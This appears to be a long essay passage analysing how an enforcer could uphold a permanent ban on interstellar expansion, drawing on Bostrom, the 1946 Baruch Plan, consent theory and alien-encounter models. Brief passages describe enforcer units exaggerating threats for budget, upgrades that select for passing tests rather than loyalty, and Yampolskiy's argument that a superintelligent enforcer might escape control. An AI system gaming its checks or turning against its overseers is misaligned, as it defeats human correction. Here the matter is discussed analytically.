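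### Selection among the enforcer's parts

Bostrom's argument about competition between powers also applies inside an enforcer, which would probably consist of many agents with their own budgets. Suppose some inspection units exaggerate threats and get slightly more money as a result. If they start with 1% of the total budget and their funding grows one percentage point a year faster than that of the honest units, they will control half of it after about 460 years, without anyone having planned it. The enforcer might then mistake ordinary shipbuilding for a conspiracy, or care mainly about its own growth. The second outcome would be particularly dangerous to a ban on expansion, because the enforcer would have the best ships and nobody could stop it from using them.

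Bostrom recognises that a singleton needs internal stability as well as freedom from outside competitors. He thinks it might ban the types of agent most likely to overthrow its constitution, in addition to using taxes to shape the competition within it.

An enforcer could be much stricter with its own staff. Selection acts only on inherited differences, so if the enforcer regularly replaced every unit with a copy of a checked original, a unit that had learned to exaggerate would not pass on the habit. Fixing the units' budgets and forbidding them to copy themselves would also help. But the enforcer would still have to upgrade its designs occasionally. It would adopt only designs that passed its tests, so over many upgrades it would select for skill at passing tests, which is not quite the same as loyalty. Constant resets might also be cruel. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that they would raise severe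 ethical problems for human minds, and AI staff might matter morally too.

### How fast the risk has to fall

Even with all these precautions, some risk of failure would remain. Bostrom expects the chance of defection to approach zero, but that may not be enough if the number of colonies keeps growing. It may not be enough for a single enforcer either. If the enforcer's risk of failure approaches zero so slowly that the sum of its risks over all time is infinite, it is certain to fail eventually.

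For example, suppose the chance of failure in period t is 1/t, starting from period 2. The chance of surviving to the end of period T is

(1/2) × (2/3) × (3/4) × … × (T − 1)/T = 1/T,

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. The risk per period approaches zero, but so does the chance of survival. If the risk is 1/t² instead, similar cancelling gives a survival chance of

(T + 1)/(2T),

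which never falls below one half. The table compares these two cases with a constant risk.

| Risk of failure in period t | Survival to period 10 | To period 100 | To period 10,000 | Forever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0.1% | 99% | 91% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 1/t | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 1/t² | 55% | 50.5% | 50.005% | 50% |

When the risk is 1/t², nearly all of the danger comes early. An enforcer that survived the first ten periods would have a 91% chance of surviving forever.

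Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, measures a falling risk by how many years at its starting level would be equally dangerous. If an enforcer reduced its risk by about a tenth every century, its entire future would be as dangerous as ten centuries at the starting level. If the risk in the first century were 1%, the enforcer would have about a 90% chance of lasting forever.

With several enforcers, the sum must include all their risks, as it did for Bostrom's colonies. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that the number of copies can grow no faster than the cube of time, because nothing can spread faster than light. If guards did multiply that fast, each one's risk would have to fall faster than 1/t⁴ for the sum to stay finite. If each guard's risk were 1/t², the expected number of failures in period t would be proportional to t³ × 1/t² = t, which keeps rising. Non-expansion has an advantage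 here because an enforcer that stays within a fixed limit need not keep adding guards.

Extra copies of the rules make them less likely to be lost, because one surviving copy is enough to preserve them. But if each copy is also an active guard, extra copies can make the ban more likely to fail, because one bad guard may be enough to break it. With ten copies that each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing the rules entirely is one in 10^20, but the chance that at least one guard fails is about 10%.

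No risk can keep falling forever, because some accidents cannot be prevented. But a ban does not have to last literally forever. An enforcer with a constant failure risk of one in a trillion per century would have a 99% chance of lasting a trillion years.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy doubts that anyone could guarantee an AI's safety for even a tiny fraction of that time. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument, permanently controlling a superintelligence is like building a perpetual motion machine. The most complex software ever written would have to run without a single bug for a century or more. Formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it, especially for a system that modifies itself and can always store part of its code somewhere else.

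This is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises perfect safety, but a weaker objection to an enforcer that only needs a very low risk of failure, because most bugs would not make it abandon the ban. Its founders could also forbid it from rewriting itself freely. But Yampolskiy is right that there would be no second chance if a superintelligent enforcer turned against its purpose, and nobody knows how to show that the risk is as low as one in a trillion.

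### One design or many

Forethought suggests that engineers could build the nightwatchmen in very different ways to enforce the same rules, so that they don't all share a flaw. But it also notes that each additional design makes it more likely that at least one is flawed.

Suppose each design has a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw, independently of the others. If every region uses the same design, the guards have a 1% chance of failing everywhere. If 20 regions each use a different design, the chance that at least one region has flawed guards is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, and the chance that all 20 do is one in 10^40. The expected share of regions with flawed guards is 1% in both cases.

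Variety therefore helps when the other regions can survive and repair a local failure, but hurts when a single failure would ruin everything, as when a rogue region triggers vacuum decay. Whether a breach of non-expansion could be repaired depends on whether the remaining guards could catch the ship. With these numbers, 20 designs would be safer than one only if the sound guards contained more than about 95% of breaches. The case for variety is stronger if a flawed guard might seize power instead of merely missing a launch, because guards with a different design could resist it.

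Putting several designs in each region and having them decide together would be better still. With three designs and a majority vote, the guards fail only if at least two designs are flawed.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one region has no sound guard | Chance that no region has one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One design everywhere | 1% | 1% |
| 20 designs, one per region | 18% | One in 10^40 |
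| The same three designs in every region, deciding by majority | 0.03% | 0.03% |

In this table, a guard with one design counts as sound if that design is sound, and a guard with several counts as sound if most of them are. The founders could use different voting rules for different decisions. If any one design could block a launch, a forbidden ship would get away only if all three were flawed, a chance of one in a million. But there would be a 3% chance that at least one was flawed, and a flawed design might block harmless ships. The founders would probably want to require at least two designs to agree before anyone used force.

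All of these figures depend on the flaws being independent. Designers who had the same education, used the same tools or worked from the same specification would tend to make the same mistakes. If a shared specification had a 0.5% chance of containing a fatal error, the risk could not fall below 0.5%, however many designs there were.

### Too rigid or too loose

Eubanks compares two strategies for lasting a very long time. One is to make many varied copies, as living things do, and accept that most will die. The other is to be a single intelligent system that predicts dangers well enough to avoid them all. Eubanks considers the first more robust, but it does not suit an enforcer, because copies that vary freely will not all keep the same rule. A single system must keep learning and may have to rewrite parts of itself to cope with dangers its designers did not foresee, so it could also rewrite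 its most important rule.

Eubanks shows that no general method can determine whether a self-modifying system will eventually drop such a rule. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Proofs about particular systems are still possible, especially if engineers have kept those systems simple. Eubanks quotes the computer scientist Byron Cook, who was aiming for tools that could settle Turing's question 99.9% of the time for programs written by people. That success rate would be very useful for ordinary software but far too low for an enforcer. Eubanks also lowers every such system's chance of survival by an incalculable amount, based on the probability that a random program stops. That probability is a poor guide to an enforcer, which nobody would choose at random.

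The founders face a similar choice when they write the rules. Forethought worries that rules that are too broad and too hard to update could prevent moral and social progress, while rules that are too narrow or too easy to update would let rogue actors exploit loopholes or change the rules for their own purposes.

There may be a best compromise, but it could still be too risky. Suppose an enforcer updates itself u times a century, and each update has a chance r of corrupting its purpose. Between updates it falls behind the people it polices, which adds a risk of d/u per century. Its total risk per century is

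ru + d/u,

which is lowest when u = √(d/r). If r is one in a million and d is 1%, the best rate is 100 updates a century, and the total risk is then one in 5,000. Updating ten times as often, or a tenth as often, would make the risk about five times greater. Even at the best rate, the enforcer would have only about a 14% chance of keeping its purpose and its advantage for a million years.

To do better, the enforcer would have to make its updates safer or fall behind more slowly. It would fall behind more slowly near technological maturity, when there was little left to invent, but people might be able to launch probes long before then. It could also stop everyone else from inventing things. *AGI and Lock-in* treats a halt to technological and philosophical progress as an extreme option for an institution that fears drift. It expresses particular confidence that a civilisation could stay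 stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could simply stagnate. The enforcer would then have little to learn and little reason to change. But this would create the fossilised society that Bostrom rejects, and people would have given up progress at home as well as expansion into space.

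## How an enforcer could arise and by what right it could rule

All these precautions assume that the founders can design an enforcer carefully before it takes power, but they might not get the chance. A government that won a war would probably enforce a ban with whatever means it already had, while one that grew out of treaties would inherit their compromises. How the enforcer came to power would also affect whether people had good reason to obey it.

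### Routes to a single power

Assadi writes that a world government could form through voluntary union or conquest. In a voluntary union, national elites would hand power to global institutions, gradually or all at once. Today's institutions can compel very little. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries use nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds to be seeking weapons, but it cannot use force against them. Assadi thinks such a body would become a world government if it could enforce its decisions directly.

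A union might also grow from a religion or ideology that does not exist yet. Someone in the year 600 wondering whether any state would unite the Middle East and North Africa would probably have compared Persia and Byzantium, and would have missed the rise of Islam.

Assadi finds it much easier to imagine nearly every country joining a union voluntarily than all of them doing so. Near-universal membership would be enough for most purposes, but a ban on expansion has to bind the countries that want to expand, and those are the most likely to stay out. Even a mostly voluntary union would therefore probably have to coerce the last few.

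Conquest could become possible if one country's economy grew much faster than the others. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might raise a country's share from 15% to perhaps 95%. That seems too high, because Britain's output rose about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative growth would raise a 15% share to about 76%.

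Even 95% of economic output might not be enough to dominate a country with nuclear weapons. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its influence, because it has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate Seoul. But a country that learned to block nuclear missiles might conquer the rest without being much richer than them. Several countries might make that advance at about the same time, and then none of them would dominate.

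Bostrom points out that an agency with a decisive lead in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology could use it to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies its security depended on. This may be the quickest route to an enforcer, and it requires the least consent. He warns that creating a singleton by force is dangerous while its opponents are still powerful, and that trying to prevent one can also be dangerous. He also suggests that a singleton created before a breakthrough in either technology might share the benefits more equally than the winner of a race to achieve it.

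Support for such an agreement might follow a catastrophe, as the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. Supporters of non-expansion could hardly rely on this, because a disaster that showed the danger of settling other stars would probably come after the settlers had left.

### Forecasts of a world state

The fourth route is gradual integration. Bostrom's main reason for expecting a singleton is that political units have grown. Assadi notes a parallel in biology, where single cells came before simple animals, and simple animals before ant colonies and wolf packs. But Assadi also observes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Someone who extrapolated from that record would expect many competing powers to continue.

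In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, Jebari and Adler (2025) argue from theories of international relations that some form of world governance is likely. They mean institutions that would greatly reduce the risk of war between states, settle disputes with an authority that states accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. They find support for this forecast in three schools of thought that usually disagree.

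Realists explain states' behaviour by their need for security. After 1945, some of them concluded that nuclear weapons would drive states to accept a common power, and James Burnham predicted in 1947 that the only alternative to a world empire was the destruction of civilisation. Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to bind countries together until war is practically impossible. World trade rose from about 25% of global output in 1972 to 63% in 2022, and Jebari and Adler infer that if world governance comes at all, it will probably come within a few centuries. Constructivists emphasise ideas such as honour and recognition, and one of them, Alexander Wendt, argues that a world state is inevitable.

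The agreement between the schools is weaker evidence than it seems, because they predict different things. Burnham expected an empire, while liberals expect something like the European Union, and Jebari and Adler count both. That is reasonable for their purpose of showing that the risk of human extinction will fall. But the European Union could not stop Britain from leaving in 2020, and a world union on the same model could not stop a member from leaving to build probes. The trade figures are also a poor guide to the next few centuries, since nearly all the rise came before 2008.

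The realist John Mearsheimer doubts that a world government will form. He argues that powerful states use international institutions as tools, so other states will not surrender their independence to these institutions. He also argues that oceans make it too hard for any state to conquer the rest. Jebari and Adler reply that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, drones and cyberattacks have made oceans much less of a barrier. They leave his argument about institutions for liberals to answer.

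Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, guesses that a world state will form within 100 to 200 years. His argument begins with the desire for recognition. People and groups want others to accept them as subjects with rights, and will sometimes die for it. Meanwhile, states with no authority above them keep developing more destructive weapons, which makes it steadily more costly to pursue recognition by force. Wendt thinks this will move the world through five stages:

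1. States treat one another as enemies without rights. They either conquer one another or wear each other out and agree to coexist.
2. States respect one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars. As weapons become more destructive, people grow less willing to die in them.
3. States settle their disputes peacefully, but nobody has to help the victim if a new aggressor appears.
4. States promise to defend one another, but any of them can still withdraw and rearm.
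5. States give up the right to use force to a world state, which guarantees equal recognition to everyone.

States can skip stages or slip backwards, but Wendt argues that only the world state is stable. He does not expect a conqueror's empire to last unless it recognises its subjects as equals, because they would otherwise keep trying to break away and suppressing them would take a lot of resources. He sees the great powers as the main obstacle, since they are strong enough to manage on their own. He thinks that in the long run smaller powers will acquire more destructive weapons or federate into new great powers, and the old ones will find it safer to join a world state.

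Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that free will leaves very little inevitable except death. This is awkward for Wendt because constructivists usually hold that people create the ideas that govern world politics and can change them. Wendt had already allowed that human choices affect the route to a world state and its timing, and that progress can stop for long periods. This makes his theory easier to reconcile with free will but very hard to test, because no delay would count against it.

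Technology could also undermine Wendt's reasoning. An enforcer run by loyal machines might suppress its subjects with little effort and not want their recognition, so an empire might last after all. Destructive weapons also push states together only while those states can reach one another. If settlers left for other stars before a world state formed, their descendants might be too far away for it to absorb.

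### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, governments seriously considered giving a single authority control of atomic energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the idea through a series of American proposals. The most detailed was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants wrote for the State Department. They assumed that inspection alone would not be enough, so they proposed that a United Nations agency own all the uranium and other raw material for bombs, and that nobody else be allowed to do dangerous atomic work. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

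The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June (his speech is in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger the world, and would license and inspect the rest. Its inspectors would have free access to every country. Any dangerous plant that the authority did not run would be illegal, so inspectors would not have to judge what the plant was for. The authority would also have the sole right to study atomic explosives, so that it would know what to look for.

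Countries would agree in advance on penalties for possessing a bomb or the material for one, seizing the authority's plants, obstructing its work, or running dangerous projects without a licence. Baruch wanted punishment to be "immediate, swift, and sure", and insisted that no great power should be able to veto it in the Security Council. He worried that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might need only 12 months to build a bomb, rather than the several years it might need if it started from nothing. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system was working.

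An enforcer of non-expansion could copy much of this. If nobody else could legally build machines able to copy themselves and leave the Solar System, finding a factory for them would be enough to prove a violation. If such factories were legal, inspectors would have the much harder task of finding the one that was secretly preparing a launch.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that put disarmament first. Countries would renounce atomic weapons and destroy all their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so it would have had to disarm before anyone knew whether the controls worked.

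At the end of December, the Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, says the plan was dead by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had so many problems that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and thought it gave them leverage over the Soviets. Monitoring was a deeper problem because inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet secrets and made the country more vulnerable to attack.

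The veto attracted much attention but probably mattered little. The American commerce secretary Henry Wallace pointed out at the time that if a country broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, without the Security Council's permission. Abolishing the veto, like any change to a voting rule, would not have given the authority an army able to defeat its most powerful members, the Soviet Union and the United States.

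In 1957, governments created the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. That lesson is reasonable for nuclear weapons, since nine countries have them today, far fewer than could have built them, and none has used one in war since 1945. The same record would be a complete failure for non-expansion, because nine powers would have expanded into space.

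### Who holds power in the meantime

Baruch's plan began with a survey that would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium and other resources while the United States still had its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have learned what they wanted and then withdrawn, having given up very little. Wallace compared it to a game in which the Russians had to show their only two cards before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. Gromyko's plan reversed the risk by asking the Americans to disarm first.

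Any power that submits to a new enforcer has to trust whoever is strongest during the transition. Suppose it would gain V if the new order were completed, but would lose L if it exposed itself and the other side then stopped. If q is the chance of completion, joining is worthwhile only if

qV > (1 − q)L, or q > L/(V + L).

If L is three times V, the power has to be more than 75% confident. The two sides could lower this threshold by dividing the process into ten equal steps and taking turns, with neither taking another step until the other had matched its last one. Each would then risk only about a tenth of L at a time, and the power would need to be only 23% confident.

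Small steps work well for exchanging secrets and dismantling stockpiles, but an enforcer built in small steps must still eventually become strong enough to defeat each of its members, or it cannot do its job. After that, a member that regretted joining could do nothing about it.

The consultants of 1946 wanted to spread the agency's plants among several countries, so that none would gain an advantage if the agency collapsed. Founders of an enforcer could spread its interceptors and shipyards in the same way. But the more of these a country hosted, the more it could seize, and a fast interceptor might also make a good settlement ship. Baruch's estimate of 12 months shows how much warning the others could lose.

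The transition would be easier before anyone had the dangerous capability. In 1946 the United States knew exactly what advantage it would be giving up, but nobody can yet launch a self-copying interstellar probe, so no power would have to surrender a monopoly on such probes. The powers would still have to trust whoever built the enforcer. A country with a decisive lead in AI might be in a stronger position than the United States was in 1946, because it could prevent its rivals from catching up.

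### Kant's objection to world monarchy

A smooth transition would not by itself give the enforcer a right to rule. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and eventually collapse into anarchy. He proposed a voluntary federation of republics that would renounce war with one another but keep their sovereignty. According to Wendt, Kant seemed to favour a federation with powers of enforcement in an earlier essay, and later presented the voluntary one as second best, partly because he thought states would refuse to submit to anything stronger.

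Wendt replies that modern technology allows a government to project force across a planet, and that a world state founded on equal recognition would be unlikely to become despotic. He concedes that each person would have very little say in such a large state. But he points out that sovereign states can already kill foreigners without answering to them, which he regards as a worse form of despotism.

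This is a good argument for a world state that ends war, but it does not justify a narrower enforcer. An enforcer that only stopped launches would leave states free to kill one another's citizens. People would give up some of their freedom without gaining the protection that Wendt's world state offers in return. The enforcer's rule would need a different justification, such as protecting people from disasters that settlers might cause.

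Kant's federation avoids despotism by giving up the power to compel its members, which Crawford's proposed federation would have. A ban on expansion would therefore last only as long as every member wanted to keep it.

### Whose consent counts

A treaty can bind the people who agree to it, but a ban that lasted a million years would also bind more than 30,000 later generations. John Locke argued that people born under a government tacitly consent to it by living there. He added that people who have consented only tacitly are free to leave, and even to found a new commonwealth in some empty part of the world. A ban on settling empty space would take away much of that freedom, which makes it harder to treat staying as consent. David Hume objected that a man carried aboard a ship asleep does not accept the captain's authority just by not jumping into the sea. His objection applies even more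 clearly to people born in a star system that nobody may leave.

Another approach is to ask what people would accept if they did not know which generation they would belong to. This might work for people who will exist whatever happens, but it is much harder to apply when the decision determines who will exist. Suppose settlers would eventually outnumber the people at home by a thousand to one. Nearly everyone alive would then owe their existence to settlement, and most would probably approve of it. Under a ban, the settlers would never exist to object, and the people at home might approve of the ban. Since either policy could have the approval of the people living under it, that approval would not show which policy was right.

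Some philosophers would say that the missing settlers still matter because their lives would have been good. That may be a strong reason to allow settlement, but it concerns the value of those lives, not consent. If only actual people can give or refuse consent, the later generations at home have the strongest complaint against the ban, since they will have to live under it. Letting settlers leave now could also wrong those generations by exposing them to dangers they could not undo. Respect for their consent therefore supports a delay, which keeps the decision open better than immediate settlement or a permanent ban would.

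### A right to leave

Under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, everyone may leave any country, including their own. But the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets governments restrict this right to protect national security or the rights of others, and a right to leave a country does not include a right to settle anywhere one likes. If many independent societies shared the Solar System, dissidents could leave one for another without breaking the ban on expansion, but they could not do this under a single world government.

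The best reply to the claim that people have a right to leave is that expansion harms others besides those who leave. Forethought identifies three such harms: a wasteful race for resources, disasters that could destroy everyone, and suffering on an astronomical scale. It concludes that colonists should not be free to set off and govern themselves entirely.

Disasters that could spread between stars provide the strongest case for enforcement. If a launch had a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten billion people, it would cause 10,000 deaths on average. The settlers' wish to live by their own rules could hardly justify imposing that risk on people who had not agreed to it. But nobody yet knows whether physics allows such disasters.

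The suffering that Forethought fears would fall mainly on people inside the colony. Outsiders could still have a duty to prevent it, just as a court may stop a parent from taking a child abroad to be abused. But that duty would not justify stopping colonists who could show that they would treat everyone well.

The race for resources is the weakest reason for a permanent ban. A settler who takes a star leaves less for everyone else, but under a permanent ban nobody else may use that star either. A ban can save the stars for later generations to share only if it is temporary.

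Even the most serious of these harms might justify only conditions on leaving. If a guard on every ship could prevent the harm, a total ban would restrict people more than necessary. Supporters of the ban therefore have to show that no safeguard would be reliable enough. That is plausible, given how reliable each nightwatchman would have to be, but it might stop being true as technology improved. Forethought acknowledges that some people would find its nightwatchmen incompatible with freedom or privacy, though those people would presumably object to a total ban too.

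### Changing the rules

If the case for a ban could weaken over time, people need a way to change the ban. Forethought would let a universal vote add prohibitions, but leaves open how people should make such decisions. Requiring unanimity would make change very difficult. If each power independently had a 90% chance of supporting a sensible reform, ten powers would all agree 35% of the time, and a hundred only 0.003% of the time. Majority voting would make change easier, but the organisers would have to decide who could vote. If software minds could copy themselves and each copy had a vote, a faction could win by making enough copies.

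Letting a simple majority repeal a ban on expansion would also be dangerous, because a single vote could end the ban irreversibly. The founders could reduce this danger by requiring repeal to win several votes in a row. Suppose people vote once a century. As long as they generally oppose expansion, a passing mood gives repeal a 1% chance of winning each vote. If they became lastingly convinced that expansion was right, the chance would rise to 90%.

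| Consecutive wins needed | Chance that passing moods end the ban within a million years | Chance that a lasting majority ends it within 1,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 63% | 99.99% |
| 3 | 1% | 99.5% |
| 5 | One in a million | 89% |

Requiring three wins would prevent nearly all accidental repeals while rarely stopping people who had changed their minds. The calculation depends on the votes being independent, which is more plausible if voters live for 80 years than for 10,000. The enforcer would also have to accept defeat, and nobody could force it to.

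The founders could instead entrench the ban in a constitution that no vote could change. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 protects some principles in this way, including human dignity. But Germans may still replace the Basic Law, and it depends on judges and citizens to uphold it. An automated enforcer with an unchangeable ban would leave people no way out, even if they all agreed the founders had made a mistake. Entrenchment is easier to justify for limits on the enforcer's own power, such as a rule that it may never settle other stars itself.

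Expert judgement would work best for technical questions. Voters and founders are poorly placed to decide whether a new machine could become a probe, and experts could respond much faster to a new danger. Baruch's plan provided for constant review of the line between dangerous and safe activities as science advanced. But experts can be wrong. The consultants of 1946 believed they could "denature" uranium so that nobody could use it in a bomb, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is not technically possible. Experts who work for the enforcer may also gain from exaggerating threats, as its inspection units might.

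One compromise would let experts tighten the technical rules immediately, but each change would expire after a few years unless voters approved it. A mistaken restriction would then delay some harmless projects for a few years. Experts should not be able to loosen the ban alone, because if they wrongly approved a launch, correcting the rule afterwards might not bring the ship back.

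## Whether a restrained order could survive expanding outsiders

Rules about voting and repeal bind only the people who live under them. A civilisation that evolved around another star would never have heard of the ban, and the descendants of anyone who left early would have little reason to respect it.

Bostrom's argument from selection depends on the singleton having no independent rivals within reach. A government that keeps everyone in the Solar System can prevent rivals from arising there, but not elsewhere.

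To make restraint hold everywhere, an enforcer of non-expansion would have to station something near every place where a rival might appear, so it would have to expand too. If it stayed at home, a rival could expand unopposed for millions of years, and the enforcer would eventually face that rival with only one star's resources. The problem would disappear if outsiders came to accept the same restraint, and would be less urgent if none were likely to arrive for a very long time.

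### Could one norm govern a galaxy?

Astronomers have studied a similar question about the zoo hypothesis, which holds that nobody has seen aliens because they have agreed not to contact Earth. Like a ban on expansion, such an agreement fails if one civilisation ignores it. Thomas Hair suggested in 2011 that the first civilisation in the Galaxy could have set the norm for all the others by passing on its customs to each newcomer. In his model, it might be alone for up to 300 million years before the others appear.

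The astrophysicist Duncan Forgan objected that distance could break this chain of influence. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, calculated for each civilisation and the next one to arise

H = c²t² − d²,

where t is the time between their first radio telescopes, d is the distance between them, and c is the speed of light. If H is positive, a signal from the older civilisation can arrive before the younger one is able to receive it, so the younger one may grow up under the older one's influence. If H is negative, the younger one develops its own customs first.

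Forgan first used a simple model that placed 100 to 10,000 civilisations at random in a ring 23,000 to 29,000 light years from the centre of the Galaxy. He ran each of five versions 10,000 times, and H kept switching between positive and negative. He then used more realistic simulations of how stars, planets and life develop. In the version where civilisations were rare, the chain broke at least once in all 30 runs, and the chain did worse in the more crowded version.

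These numbers seem to contain an error of scale. Light crosses the ring in at most about 59,000 years, so the longest gaps in the sparse simulation, about 300 million years, should give values of H in the billions in Forgan's units. He reports early values of about 2,000, which he takes to mean a lead of about 50 million years, but light would cover the corresponding distance in about 146,000 years. If the simulations made light hundreds of times too slow, they found far too many breaks.

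A rough calculation with the correct speed suggests that his conclusion holds only in a crowded galaxy. If N civilisations arise at dates that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and light takes an average of D years to travel between two of them, the expected number of breaks is about

N²D / (2σ√π).

For Forgan's ring, D is about 33,000 years. With σ at 1.5 billion years, one of the values he used, there would be 0.06 breaks for 100 civilisations, 6 for 1,000, and about 600 for 10,000. A few scattered civilisations could probably each hear from the one before, if that one lasted long enough to send a message.

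Even if the chain breaks, a still older civilisation might reach a newcomer and influence it. Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, allowed for this by sorting civilisations into groups. The first to arise leads the first group. Others join if the leader's signals could reach them before they emerged, and if both civilisations live long enough to communicate. The earliest one left out then leads a second group, and so on. Forgan calls the result a Galactic Club if there is only one group, and cliques if there are several.

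Forgan ran the model 30 times for each setting. When civilisations lasted about 100,000 years and their arrival dates had a standard deviation of 100 million years, every civilisation was on its own until there were more than 300. With a standard deviation of only one million years, more than 1,000 civilisations formed three groups, give or take one. He then fixed the number of civilisations at 500 and varied how long they lasted. A single club became possible once the average lifetime passed about 250,000 years, and it formed more easily when the arrival dates were close together.

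The paper's abstract gives a different threshold, an average lifetime of several million years. The higher figure is easier to believe. Even with a standard deviation of one million years, most civilisations arise over about four million years, so a leader that lasted 250,000 years would be gone before most of the others appeared. On either figure, a club needs long-lived civilisations that arise at nearly the same time, because one exceptionally old civilisation was not enough to unite the rest. Forgan thinks such timing is unlikely. Gamma-ray bursts might reset evolution on many planets together, but only within a few thousand parsecs (one parsec is 3.26 light years).

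The model also tends to overstate the club's membership, because it counts every civilisation that could have heard the norm in time, whether or not it would have agreed. Cliques that met later might negotiate a common rule, agree to differ, or submit to the strongest. Forgan concludes that if a norm of non-contact holds across the whole Galaxy, somebody has probably imposed it. A restrained power could stay at home and broadcast its reasons for doing so, but it would have to travel to impose restraint on others.

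### When outsiders might arrive

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimated when humanity's descendants would meet civilisations that did not restrain themselves. If intelligent life requires n very improbable steps, the chance that it has appeared by time t grows as tⁿ. Since most stars will outlast the Sun, many by a factor of hundreds, most civilisations should appear long after ours. Hanson and colleagues explain humanity's early appearance by proposing that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, leaving no empty space where later ones could arise.

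Hanson and colleagues assume that these "grabby" civilisations all spread at the same speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and never give it up except to one another. They estimate that n is about 6, with 3 to 12 plausible, based on the history of life on Earth. The rate at which grabby civilisations appear can be estimated from the date humanity appeared, if that date is typical of when such civilisations originate. Hanson and colleagues infer that they spread at more than half the speed of light because we see none in the sky. Slow expanders would be visible as huge patches long before they arrived, whereas fast ones arrive soon after their light.

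On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The times for two versions of the model are below.

| Chance of a meeting | Half the speed of light, n = 6 | Three quarters of the speed of light, n = 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Within 19 million years | Within 6 million years |
| 25% | Within 488 million years | Within 188 million years |
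| 75% | Within 2.2 billion years | Within 882 million years |

These times assume that our descendants also expand and meet the aliens partway. If our descendants stay home, the aliens have to travel the whole distance, which takes at least twice as long. Restraint therefore delays the encounter, but the outsiders take everything in between. Hanson and colleagues expect each grabby civilisation to end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even with a large defensive advantage, a power with one star could hold out against only a tiny fraction of such a civilisation's resources.

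On this model, aliens pose little threat to a ban meant to last a million years, since the chance of an encounter in that time is well below 1%, but they would probably cause a ban meant to last several billion years to fail. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson predicts a ban on colonisation and accepts that it would put a civilisation at "a great disadvantage" against a grabby one. He thinks the government might ignore this anyway, because a threat perhaps a billion years away would matter little compared with immediate concerns. People could also point out that nobody had proved grabby aliens exist.

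Ignoring the threat might be reasonable for a government that thinks only about itself. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of falling in any century, its chance of lasting a billion years would be about 0.005%. Once it fell, its people might start expanding hundreds of millions of years before outsiders arrived. Outsiders are therefore most dangerous to a society whose ban on expansion works extremely well, because its people would still be confined to one star when the outsiders came.

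The estimate is very uncertain. Hanson and colleagues call their model "plausibly over-simplified" and mention that real expansions might vary in speed, stop or die out. The puzzle about timing largely disappears if intelligent life needs only one or two improbable steps and can't arise around long-lived stars. Moore (2022), in a review for the website Centauri Dreams, considers the framework a significant advance but questions some of its assumptions. One reader of the review objected that grabby aliens behave suspiciously like modern humans. Another replied that the model holds even if typical aliens aren't grabby, because the few that are would dominate the future.

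Seeing no alien civilisations is also weak evidence of safety. Ivliev argues that machines using little energy could spread without creating a visible frontier, and Hanson and colleagues accept that their estimate of how fast grabby civilisations expand would no longer hold if those civilisations changed space only subtly.

A restrained power might decide to stay at home only until it saw somebody coming. Suppose outsiders begin expanding D light years away at a fraction v of the speed of light. Their first light arrives after D years, by which time their frontier is only D(1 − v) light years away. If the restrained power then expands at the same speed, it covers

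D(1 − v)/2

light years before the frontiers meet. Had both sides started together, it would have covered D/2. At half the speed of light, waiting costs half the distance, but at 99% it costs 99% of it. With D at 100 million light years, the late starter would still get 25 million light years in the first case and 500,000 in the second.

A restrained power could plan to expand only if it sighted outsiders expanding. This would keep the stars empty as long as nobody else tried to settle them. But the power would have to remain able to launch large numbers of self-copying probes at short notice, and an enforcer at home would be trying to prevent anyone from having that ability. A faction that wanted to leave would also have a strong motive to report a false sighting.

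### Guarding the stars without using them

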